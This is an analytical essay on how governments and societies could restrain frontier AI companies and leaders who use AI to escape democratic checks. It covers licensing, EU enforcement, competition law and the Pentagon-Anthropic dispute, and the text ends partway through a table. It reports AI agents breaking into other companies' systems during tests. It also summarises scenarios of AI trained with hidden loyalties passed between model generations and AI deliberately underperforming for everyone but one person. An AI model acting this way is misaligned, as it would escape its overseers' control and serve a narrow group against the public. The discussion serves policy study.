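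An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the courts had little time to help. Even if a judge had ruled as quickly as the Supreme Court did on Truman's steel seizure, the decision would have come 36 days after the models returned. The export control statute also exempts these decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger must show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

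The order also left Anthropic's American employees legally free to keep using the models. If a similar order kept a model from customers for a year while its developer used it for research, the order could increase the developer's lead over everyone else.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can do something. The June 2 order expressly disclaimed any such requirement for AI models, but Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the argument in detail in another article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress.

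Conner argues that no single step created the system. After the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed on June 26 and shared the names of the first users with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, opened the announcement with "Bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited 12 days for approval that no law required.

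OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and two cases in one month are not many. But the company objected even as it complied. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want such government vetting to become the "long-term default". Conner's think tank, the Center for American Progress, is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary licensing regime.

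The main counterargument is that courts would immediately block a permit system with no basis in statute, as a Just Security article on the executive order predicted. They probably would if a company sued. But a company whose next model depends on the government's goodwill has a strong reason not to sue, and a threat can work for years if nobody challenges it in court.

An ordinary licensing law would state the standard companies had to meet and let them appeal. Conner notes that outsiders don't even know which models the unpublished framework covers or whether companies that join can share models with foreign governments. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

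Congress could replace this arrangement with a plan by Senator Mark Kelly, which Kornbluh describes. It would give expert agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, much as the government already does for dangerous germs. The agencies would need far more staff than they have. The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs, about 210 times the AI testing centre's budget.

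Licensing has limits even with a good law behind it. It favours companies that can afford the paperwork. It may also conflict with freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building in protections because nobody knows whether courts will treat a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as speech. Licensing also can't help a government recall a model that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The June order worked because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off.

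### The "morally binding" accord

The White House took a much gentler approach on September 29, when Trump signed a joint commitment with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". According to the document, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

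Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions open. Companies can also adopt such controls much sooner than Congress can require them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six companies agreed to in early December. By December 31 each company should have an auditor, an internal team to monitor safety and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

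Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce its agreement with the developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but, according to Görgen, didn't say what they would be. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company for deceiving customers with a false promise, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies.

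The accord deals mainly with models that hack or misbehave. It might make models safer, but it doesn't correct concentrated power, because a company could keep every promise in it and still gain as much control over a government as the company's leaders wanted.

### What the European Union can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

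Three per cent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' worth:

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11.

A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. According to Kornbluh, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, and $2 billion is less than 0.2% of that. The Act also bases the fine on the previous year's revenue, so a fine equal to 11 days of that revenue would equal less than four days of current revenue if revenue had tripled. A developer that expected to gain a decisive lead from breaking the rules might be willing to pay the fine.

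A sales ban could cost the company much more than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of its revenue, the revenue lost in the first 55 days of a ban there would equal the maximum fine, and the loss would keep growing until the ban ended. But European hospitals and ministries would lose the model too, so the more they depended on it, the harder the Commission would find it to impose a ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that in October the Commission's AI Office was looking into how the two companies' agents had broken into other companies' systems. Bloomberg has since reported that formal investigations could open as early as December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies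 to its questions.

Constantin notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and many of the break-ins happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these agents to get out, so the exemption may still apply.

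The Commission has a good counterargument, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. The answer may depend on whether the model behind each break-in was already on sale in Europe. If it was, its developer could hardly claim to be doing pre-market research.

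### Competition cases

Competition law can go further than the AI Act. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its annual revenue for breaking competition rules, and courts can order a breakup. But being large isn't illegal in Europe or the United States, so an authority has to show that a company abused its position, made an illegal agreement or plans a harmful merger.

Britain's competition authority took 15 months just to decide whether it had the power to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI properly. It began looking at the partnership in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back. In March 2025 it concluded that it couldn't review the partnership as a merger. Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI, but the authority did not find that this had grown into control.

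Authorities can act much sooner if they don't wait for a final decision. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that would keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December, while its investigation continued, and the European Commission opened its own case that month. Rival companies can also sue, as Musk's xAI did in August 2025, claiming that Apple's deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones illegally shut out competitors.

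These cases are about access to customers. They could stop a popular app from favouring its owner's AI, which would help keep several developers in business. They offer much less protection against a developer that uses its best model only internally. Such a developer has no sales of that model to examine, and courts in both places rarely force a company to share its assets with rivals.

### Who controls the company

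A government can also try to influence who controls a company. State attorneys general did this with OpenAI, which began as a charity. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have a legal duty to protect charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and in October the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan.

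They obtained important conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and the directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' profits in safety and security decisions. These rules could restrain a chief executive without giving the president any new power. But they depend on directors willing to use them, and at the time almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

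The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI had been a charity. They would have much less over Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which is a business with a public purpose in its charter. Under Delaware law, the right to sue directors who ignore that purpose belongs to shareholders. An attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that seriously abuses it, but such a drastic step is hard to imagine against a developer with millions of customers.

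### Regulating AI like a utility, or owning it

If one developer got so far ahead that others could not compete, a government could regulate it like an electricity company. The developer would have to serve every customer on fair terms, and a commission would approve its prices. In the United States, this would almost certainly need a new law. In January 2025, a federal court threw out an attempt to regulate internet providers in a similar way because the existing statute didn't support it.

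Utility regulators often let a company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its investment:

permitted revenue = operating costs + rate of return × assets.

If a regulator limited a developer to a 10% return on its investment, a developer with $100 billion of data centres could make a profit of $10 billion a year. If it doubled its data centres, it could make $20 billion. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this kind of rule can encourage companies to invest too much. In AI, it would reward the most powerful company for acquiring even more computing power. A price cap would avoid most of this problem, but the regulator would have to keep changing it as costs fell.

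Public ownership gives a government the most control. Governments can also act quickly. In April 2025, the British Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers run British Steel's main plant without buying it. That August, the American government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. But taking over a frontier developer would cost far more, since the US Constitution requires fair compensation. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year.

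Nationalising an AI developer would put its models under the same people who command the army. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay on overpowering nations, argued that partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a company taking over the state, and fairly worrying in its own right. A minority stake is less dangerous, but the government would then profit from the company it was supposed to restrain.

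### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra worries that one company will pull far ahead. She considers keeping several developers level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in two rules that would limit what the leading company could do with its advantage.

The first would require a company to sell any model that it uses internally. Customers, including rivals and government agencies, could then use the same AI for their own research and defence. It would also close the gap in the June order, because a government that blocked the sale of a model would also stop the company from using it internally.

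A company could easily obey such a rule in name only. It might charge a price that nobody could afford, or run a million copies for its own researchers and sell access to only a thousand. The rule would need to limit prices and guarantee customers a share of computing power, which brings back most of the difficulties of utility regulation. The rule would also push companies to release dangerous models, unless it applied only to approved customers or allowed time for testing. A 30-day delay would give the company a lead over its customers of about 1.2 points on Epoch AI's index at the recent trend of 14 points a year. If progress were seven times faster, the lead would be about 8 points.

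An inspector could check compliance by comparing the company's use of computing power with a list of the models it sells. Large amounts of unexplained computing would be suspicious. But developers constantly produce slightly different versions of a model, and an ordinary model can become much more useful with better tools around it. The law would have to define when a version differs enough to count as a new model.

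Cotra's second rule would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. An AI workforce that refused illegal orders would be much less useful for a power grab. The rule would do little about a company that gained power legally through mergers, lobbying or good products. It would also give more power to whoever writes and interprets the law, which is a serious weakness if the legislature does whatever the president wants.

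To verify this rule, inspectors would have to examine how the company trained the model, since a loyalty might stay hidden in the finished model. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer carries out 1,000 training runs and inspectors examine 100 at random. If planting a loyalty takes only one run, they have a 10% chance of picking it. If it takes ten, their chance of picking at least one is about 65%. They would also have to recognise signs of the loyalty in the runs they examine. It would be safer to record every run automatically and require several people to approve each one, so that a chief executive couldn't act alone.

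Cotra acknowledges that a third party would need to verify compliance with both rules. An embedded assessor with full access to training records and computing logs could do much of this verification.

### Can democracies restrain companies at all?

Some critics think that none of these instruments addresses a deeper problem, which is that democratic states have never effectively restrained private economic power. The breakup of Standard Oil gives this view some support. It made John D. Rockefeller richer, because shares in the separate companies rose.

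Governments have sometimes corrected concentrations of power. AT&T lost control of local telephone service, and high taxes, unions and financial regulation accompanied a large fall in the richest Americans' share of income between the 1930s and the 1970s. These successes came late and some faded, but people benefited from them for decades.

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI systems are starting to act in ways that the law can't classify as legal or illegal. An AI isn't a legal person, has no intentions that a court can judge and doesn't fear punishment. Governments also lose the ability to control these systems as they build them into their own work. This argument applies to authoritarian states as well.

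This is a problem if nobody can trace what an AI did back to a person or company. But a court doesn't need to punish the AI if it can hold the developer responsible. A lawsuit in California is testing this. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a state computer crime law when its agents hacked Hugging Face, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the plaintiffs win, at least some of what Veitch calls "a-legal" will fall under ordinary company liability.

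A government can still see a company and stop it, which is the simplest reply to both objections. A frontier developer has offices, employees, bank accounts and enormous data centres that need electricity. The best evidence is the June order, which took two of the world's most capable models offline with one letter. For this reason, some forecasters think a company is less likely to seize power than a head of government is.

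The reply is convincing about a government's ability to stop a product today, but less so about a company's power in general. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion less than five months after its models came back. It also obeyed the June letter immediately. The order would have been a much harder test of the government's power if the company had refused, or if the army had needed Mythos 5 that week.

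### When the remedy strengthens the president

Stopping a company can concentrate power in the government instead. Before June, each American developer mostly decided for itself when to release a model. If all of them now wait for the administration's approval, one group of officials makes decisions that several companies used to make separately.

Conner gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. He could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. He could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor his family had invested in. He could secretly demand that a model give certain answers. None of these abuses would necessarily leave a public record.

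There is no proof that the administration used the June order to punish Anthropic. Mayer Brown thinks public information supported the concern about foreign military intelligence. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February over designating it a supply chain risk. Adam Thierer worries in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that such powers could be used against "politically unfavored actors". If governments published their reasons, it would be easier to tell a real security decision from revenge.

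Conner would keep the power to stop a model, but he wants Congress to define it, make it temporary, require disclosure and let courts review each order. He also suggests that Congress might be able to override the president, but this would be a weaker check than it sounds. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has generally had to pass a new law to cancel such an order. The president can veto that law, and then needs only 34 of the 100 senators to keep the order in force. If every order expired after 30 days unless Congress renewed it, the president would need a majority in both chambers.

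Giving this power to an independent agency may not make it safer, because, as Kornbluh points out, the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will. She suggests writing firm duties and deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect if officials miss a deadline. She would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. A president who wanted to protect a friendly company couldn't dismiss these plaintiffs and would have to defeat them in court.

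## How a society can correct a government that uses AI to escape its checks

Citizens who win a lawsuit against an AI company can expect the government to enforce the judgment. If the government itself is gaining too much power, the officials and police who would enforce a judgment against it work for the leader they would have to restrain.

nonplus considers this the likelier danger. Heads of government account for most of the forecast's 23% chance of control by fewer than 25 people, and AI company leaders for only about 8%. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The 23% is largely a gut estimate, and it takes for granted that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Anyone who gives these two assumptions together only a 50% chance would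 get 11.5% from the same reasoning, plus the chance of such an outcome without them.

Citizens of democracies still have checks on their government that they could lose, but citizens of existing autocracies lost most of theirs before AI arrived, so pressure on those governments would have to come largely from abroad.

### How a leader could stop needing people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that would let a leader seize power with very little help: AI loyal to one person, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

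Military robots could become loyal to one person through an ordinary disagreement about command. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival country are rising. The head of state, who is lawfully the commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so in some circumstances they would carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army signs the contract. A better rule is hard to write because a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires, and the robots would have to follow one of them.

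The report considers company executives the most likely source of hidden loyalties, especially once AI systems have replaced the engineers who might have noticed them. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty on to the next, long before an army tests the finished product. A president could be behind such a scheme but could also be its victim, because a leader who replaces disobedient generals with AI may end up depending on the AI's developer instead.

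A few people could gain exclusive access to the most advanced AI. Rising costs might leave only a few developers able to build it, or a government might merge them into one national project. Within a project, managers might restrict the most dangerous models to a handful of people, while the chief executive or head of state demands unrestricted use. That leader would then have better legal and political advice than the opposition, the courts and the legislature.

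Each of these makes the others easier to achieve. For example, an AI with a hidden loyalty could do its best work for one person and deliberately perform badly for everyone else, effectively giving that person exclusive access to its full capabilities.

The report also covers backsliding, in which a head of state removes checks from within the political system. This requires much less advanced technology than a robot army. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could examine the tax affairs of every opposition donor and leave its own donors alone. Each investigation might be lawful, and a court that reviewed them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

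### The refusals behind each check

A constitution can give judges, legislators and voters the right to stop a leader, but they can succeed only if many other people refuse to carry out the leader's unlawful orders.

| Check | Whose refusal it relies on | What automation could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Officials who won't spend money without its approval, and troops who won't keep members out | Staff who could stop a payment or later testify about it | The right to pass laws and remove the leader |
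| Courts | Officials and police who won't ignore a ruling | Anyone in an agency who would follow the judge's reading of the law over the leader's | The right to rule, and the publicity a ruling brings |
| Elections | Local officials who won't falsify a count, and security forces who won't protect a loser | Independent people at each stage of the count | The vote itself |
| Civil service | Employees who resign, leak or work slowly | Nearly all of this | Staff who maintain and supervise the AI |
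| Armed forces and police | Soldiers who won't fire on citizens or arrest politicians | Nearly all of this, in the automated units | Human units, if they are strong enough to matter |
| Protest and strikes | Workers who stop work, and soldiers who sympathise with them | The economic damage of a strike and the hesitation of the troops | A visible sign of how many people object |

South Korea's parliament depended on people refusing orders in December 2024, when it voted down President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law within hours. Yoon had sent troops to the building. Members climbed over fences to get in, and their staff piled furniture against the doors. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, which he did not do. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens who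 had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly. If the troops had been machines, parliament might not have had enough members in the room to vote, even though its legal powers would have been the same.

American courts depend on the executive even for routine enforcement. The marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, whose head the president can dismiss. Elections also depend on people who will report a count their own side dislikes. In January 2021, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, refused President Trump's request to find him 11,780 more votes.

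Refusing an order can help even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line did as Nixon asked. But the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office ten months later. An AI that obeyed at once would have dismissed the prosecutor without alerting anyone that something was wrong. Such a warning would also help the allies in Svolik's model, who need to know when to act together.

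Protest relies on similar hesitation among soldiers and officials. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They attribute much of the difference to nonviolent campaigns' larger turnout and to soldiers and officials changing sides. If the police were automated, a large protest could still embarrass the government but couldn't persuade the police to change sides.

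Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the protection could disappear. Take an illegal order that fails if any one of *n* people refuses it, and let each of them refuse with probability *q*, independently of the others. The order succeeds with probability

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 5% and the order needs 60 people, it succeeds about 5% of the time. If AI that always obeys replaces 50 of them, the chance rises to 60%. With three people left, it is 86%. In every case, the government could truthfully report that people were still involved.

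People don't decide independently whether to obey orders. Soldiers watch each other, so both refusal and obedience can spread through a unit. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case because they may all make the same decision. This would be reassuring if developers could make AI that reliably followed the law, but disastrous if the model were loyal to the wrong people.

### Would AI work well for an autocrat?

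Replacing people with AI would help a ruler less if the AI's information about the country were badly distorted. In 2022 the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that this is likely. Autocrats already struggle to find out what is happening because citizens and officials are afraid to tell them. An AI trained on what those people write will learn the same errors, and the ruler may trust it more than a nervous adviser because it seems objective.

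Eddie Yang, another political scientist, tested part of this argument with data on censorship in China. AI was less accurate at deciding what to censor when its training data came from a more heavily censored and repressed population. Its accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people began to write what they really thought. More data didn't easily fix this, although material from freer countries helped. Today's large language models may be less affected than the systems Yang studied because they are trained on text from all over the world.

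Other research on China shows AI helping the authorities. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new products. Xu Xu found in 2021 that digital surveillance led Chinese counties to arrest more activists and spend more on public security, while providing fewer public goods. This supports the fear that rulers will do less for citizens once they have a cheaper way to prevent revolt.

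These findings are compatible. An autocrat can misjudge the economy for years and still control the capital. People can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces, so bad information probably weakens an autocrat's ability to govern more than the ability to break up a demonstration.

A ruler's misjudgements can give a society a chance to restore democracy, though. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy worldwide, reports that a few countries recovered democracy after an autocrat overestimated their popularity and called a referendum. An AI that told its ruler only good news could make such mistakes more common. But losing a referendum ends a ruler's power only if somebody enforces the result. The Chinese studies involve AI that helps human police, so they don't show how a government would respond to defeat if it no longer needed those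 police.

### How often countries have reversed a democratic decline

V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1 on an index of electoral democracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses this index to identify episodes of decline. An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10. The paper treats the decline as reversed if a similarly substantial recovery starts within five years after the decline's last year. Argentina's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after a coup in 1966 and was back at 0.57 by 1974, so that decline counts as reversed. The decline under the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 does not, because the gap between decline and recovery was six years.

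By this definition, countries reversed 98 of the 204 declines that had finished by 2022, or 48%. The share was 42% for declines before the mid-1990s and 70% for those since then. A later count that runs to 2023 gives 102 reversals out of 198, or 52%.

These shares make recovery look easier than it is for a democracy, because they include dictatorships that became harsher and then returned to normal. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) finds that more than half of the reversals that brought a country back to roughly its old score began and ended without democracy. A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 covers only declines that began in democracies. Of the 49 since 1994 whose outcome is known, 41 ended with the country no longer a democracy, and 54% of those countries soon became democracies again. So once a serious decline has begun, a country is much more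 likely to lose democracy and regain it than to stop the decline in time.

Successful countries halted their democratic decline within four years of its start, on average, and reversed it within six. V-Dem found no democracy that had returned to its previous level after a decline of more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia, where the outcome was still uncertain. This limit is a little less firm than it looks, because the definition of a reversal excludes countries that stay autocratic for more than five years after their decline ends. Chile, for example, became a democracy again in 1990, 17 years after Augusto Pinochet's coup.

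The conditions that helped are fairly consistent across cases. Independent courts could block a leader's attempts to remove other checks. Free and fair elections run by an independent authority contributed to almost half of the reversals between 2000 and 2023. Opposition parties did better when they formed a broad alliance, especially early on. Large protests often helped but sometimes led to more repression, and foreign pressure worked only where the country already had a strong democratic movement. Legislatures could do very little once a decline was under way. Attempts to remove the leader by irregular means were the most likely to end in democratic breakdown.

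Many recent recoveries of democracy have not lasted. Bianchi and colleagues studied countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 82% of them kept their recovered level of democracy for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and neither was still a democracy in the sixth year. The previous rulers' appointees stayed in courts and ministries, and some new leaders kept the powers they had inherited because it suited them. Zambia was often cited as a recovery after the opposition won its 2021 election, but in 2026 the Journal of Democracy published an essay accusing the new government of the abuses it had campaigned against.

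The number of countries becoming less democratic rose from 42 in 2023 to 45 in 2024, while 19 were becoming more democratic, according to *Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025).

### What changes when the state is automated

People ran the state in all of these cases. Officials obeyed the courts that helped, and people counted the votes in the elections. Some of the earlier recoveries also followed liberation by foreign armies in the Second World War, which is unlikely to happen to the country with the strongest AI. V-Dem's data are good evidence that determined opponents can win against a leader who still needs people to run the state, but they provide little evidence about whether opponents can win against a leader who doesn't.

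They are more useful as a guide to timing. Countries that halted their decline took four years on average, which is about one electoral cycle, and a government can lawfully lengthen that cycle. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed a constitutional amendment that extended his term from five years to seven and moved the next general election from 2028 to 2030. He did not need AI to gain those two years, which are half the average time countries took to halt their decline, but a leader who was automating the police could use them to finish automating it.

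A new government would also have to deal with the AI it inherited. It would be tempted to keep the old regime's surveillance system, just as governments have been tempted to keep emergency powers. It could dismiss a disloyal general in a day, but might be unable to tell which AI systems had been secretly designed to serve the old regime. However, AI systems could be easier to replace than officials. Poland's government has spent years fighting over judges whom the previous ruling party appointed, whereas a new government with trustworthy engineers could replace an AI system in every office at once. Automation might therefore make a recovery faster, provided that the opposition managed to take office and get control of the AI systems.

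### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 an AI company tried to bar the American government from two uses of its models, and the government tried to punish the company. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

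On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

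Anthropic sued on March 9. Lin suspended the measures on March 26, only 27 days after Trump's order, and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are equally hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had become so hostile in public. Yet it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and was discussing the use of the newer Mythos model in sensitive work.

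Anthropic has done less well in a separate case in Washington, DC. The department had also designated it under a 2018 law that sends challenges straight to the appeals court there (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). On April 8 that court declined to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against courts managing how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reports. They heard full arguments in May and seemed sceptical of Anthropic's position. The case was still undecided at the end of August, and the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic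 blacklist*, 2026).

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a leader couldn't easily remove every safeguard, since governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own. In this dispute, the department indeed could not make Anthropic sign. But it could look for a supplier with fewer objections, and Hegseth told the company that he had many to choose from. In June, a Pentagon official said the move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports. Lin's ruling doesn't require the department to return to Anthropic.

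Anthropic's refusal was also weaker than a soldier's. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order is, but Anthropic couldn't directly see what the department did with Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

The courts did show that they could protect a company that says no to the government. This matters because other suppliers were watching. If the ban had stood, any of them could have concluded that it might lose all of its government business and many of its private customers if it objected. But a company with less money might not have survived long enough to win in court.

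### Who should decide what the army does with AI?

Trump held that the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints should decide how the military fights. Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. There is a serious democratic argument for this position. Voters choose the president and Congress, and the law limits what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If they can rule out some lawful uses because of their views on surveillance, another company could rule out others to protect its business abroad.

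Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Part of the company's case was that it didn't believe Claude was reliable enough to select and attack targets safely by itself. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could use such data to study everyone's movements, which analysts could never have done by hand. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer likewise told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

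The government is right that a company shouldn't have the last word on defence, but this doesn't justify punishing a company for declining to sell. Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on what other developers can supply. When several have similar models, a refusal by one of them causes the government some delay and expense and gives citizens little protection. If one developer is far ahead, its refusal could stop a dangerous government, but the same power could let the company dictate terms to a legitimate one.

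The "all lawful uses" standard has its own weakness, because the executive branch is the first to decide what is lawful, often in classified programmes that judges rarely see. The wiretapping that began in 2001 continued for years under the administration's own reading of the law, despite the warrant rules adopted after the Church Committee.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would bind every supplier, so the department couldn't avoid them by changing companies. Voters could also remove the legislators who set them. A president could veto the bill, or sign it and secretly ignore it. Congress would learn of the violation only if someone who worked on the system noticed and reported it.

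## How to keep decisions reversible before anything goes wrong

A legislature that catches a government or a supplier breaking the law still needs another way to get the work done.

Tran uses the term "retained option value", the last of the five conditions in the review, for the practical alternatives an institution still has after making a commitment. These might include changing the system, moving to another supplier, returning to a simpler process, or running the service without the AI. An alternative counts only if the institution could use it with the time and money it has while keeping the service at an acceptable standard. A list of other vendors or a contract clause that allows the institution to leave is weak evidence of that. A rehearsed move to another supplier, a funded plan and staff who still know the work are much stronger evidence. Buying from a domestic company doesn't necessarily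 make leaving easier.

### A benefits ministry and its AI supplier

Imagine a ministry that pays benefits to two million people. It employs 1,000 caseworkers at $60,000 each, or $60 million a year. An AI company offers to assess every claim for $15 million, which would save $45 million a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the ministry simply accepts, two million people will depend on one company for their income. A government that wanted to investigate the company or block one of its mergers would have to keep that in mind. So the ministry decides to spend part of the savings on being able to leave.

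| What the ministry keeps | What makes it usable | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Its data | A full weekly copy, including the reasons for past decisions, in a format other systems can read | $1 million |
| People who can do the work | 100 caseworkers who decide a tenth of claims by hand, and ten engineers | $7.5 million |
| Contract rights | Leaving at 90 days' notice, a fixed price during the move, and access to the system's records | $0.5 million |
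| A second supplier | A company that uses a different underlying model and handles another tenth of claims | $3 million |
| A yearly drill | A week in which the caseworkers and the second supplier handle all urgent claims | $1 million |

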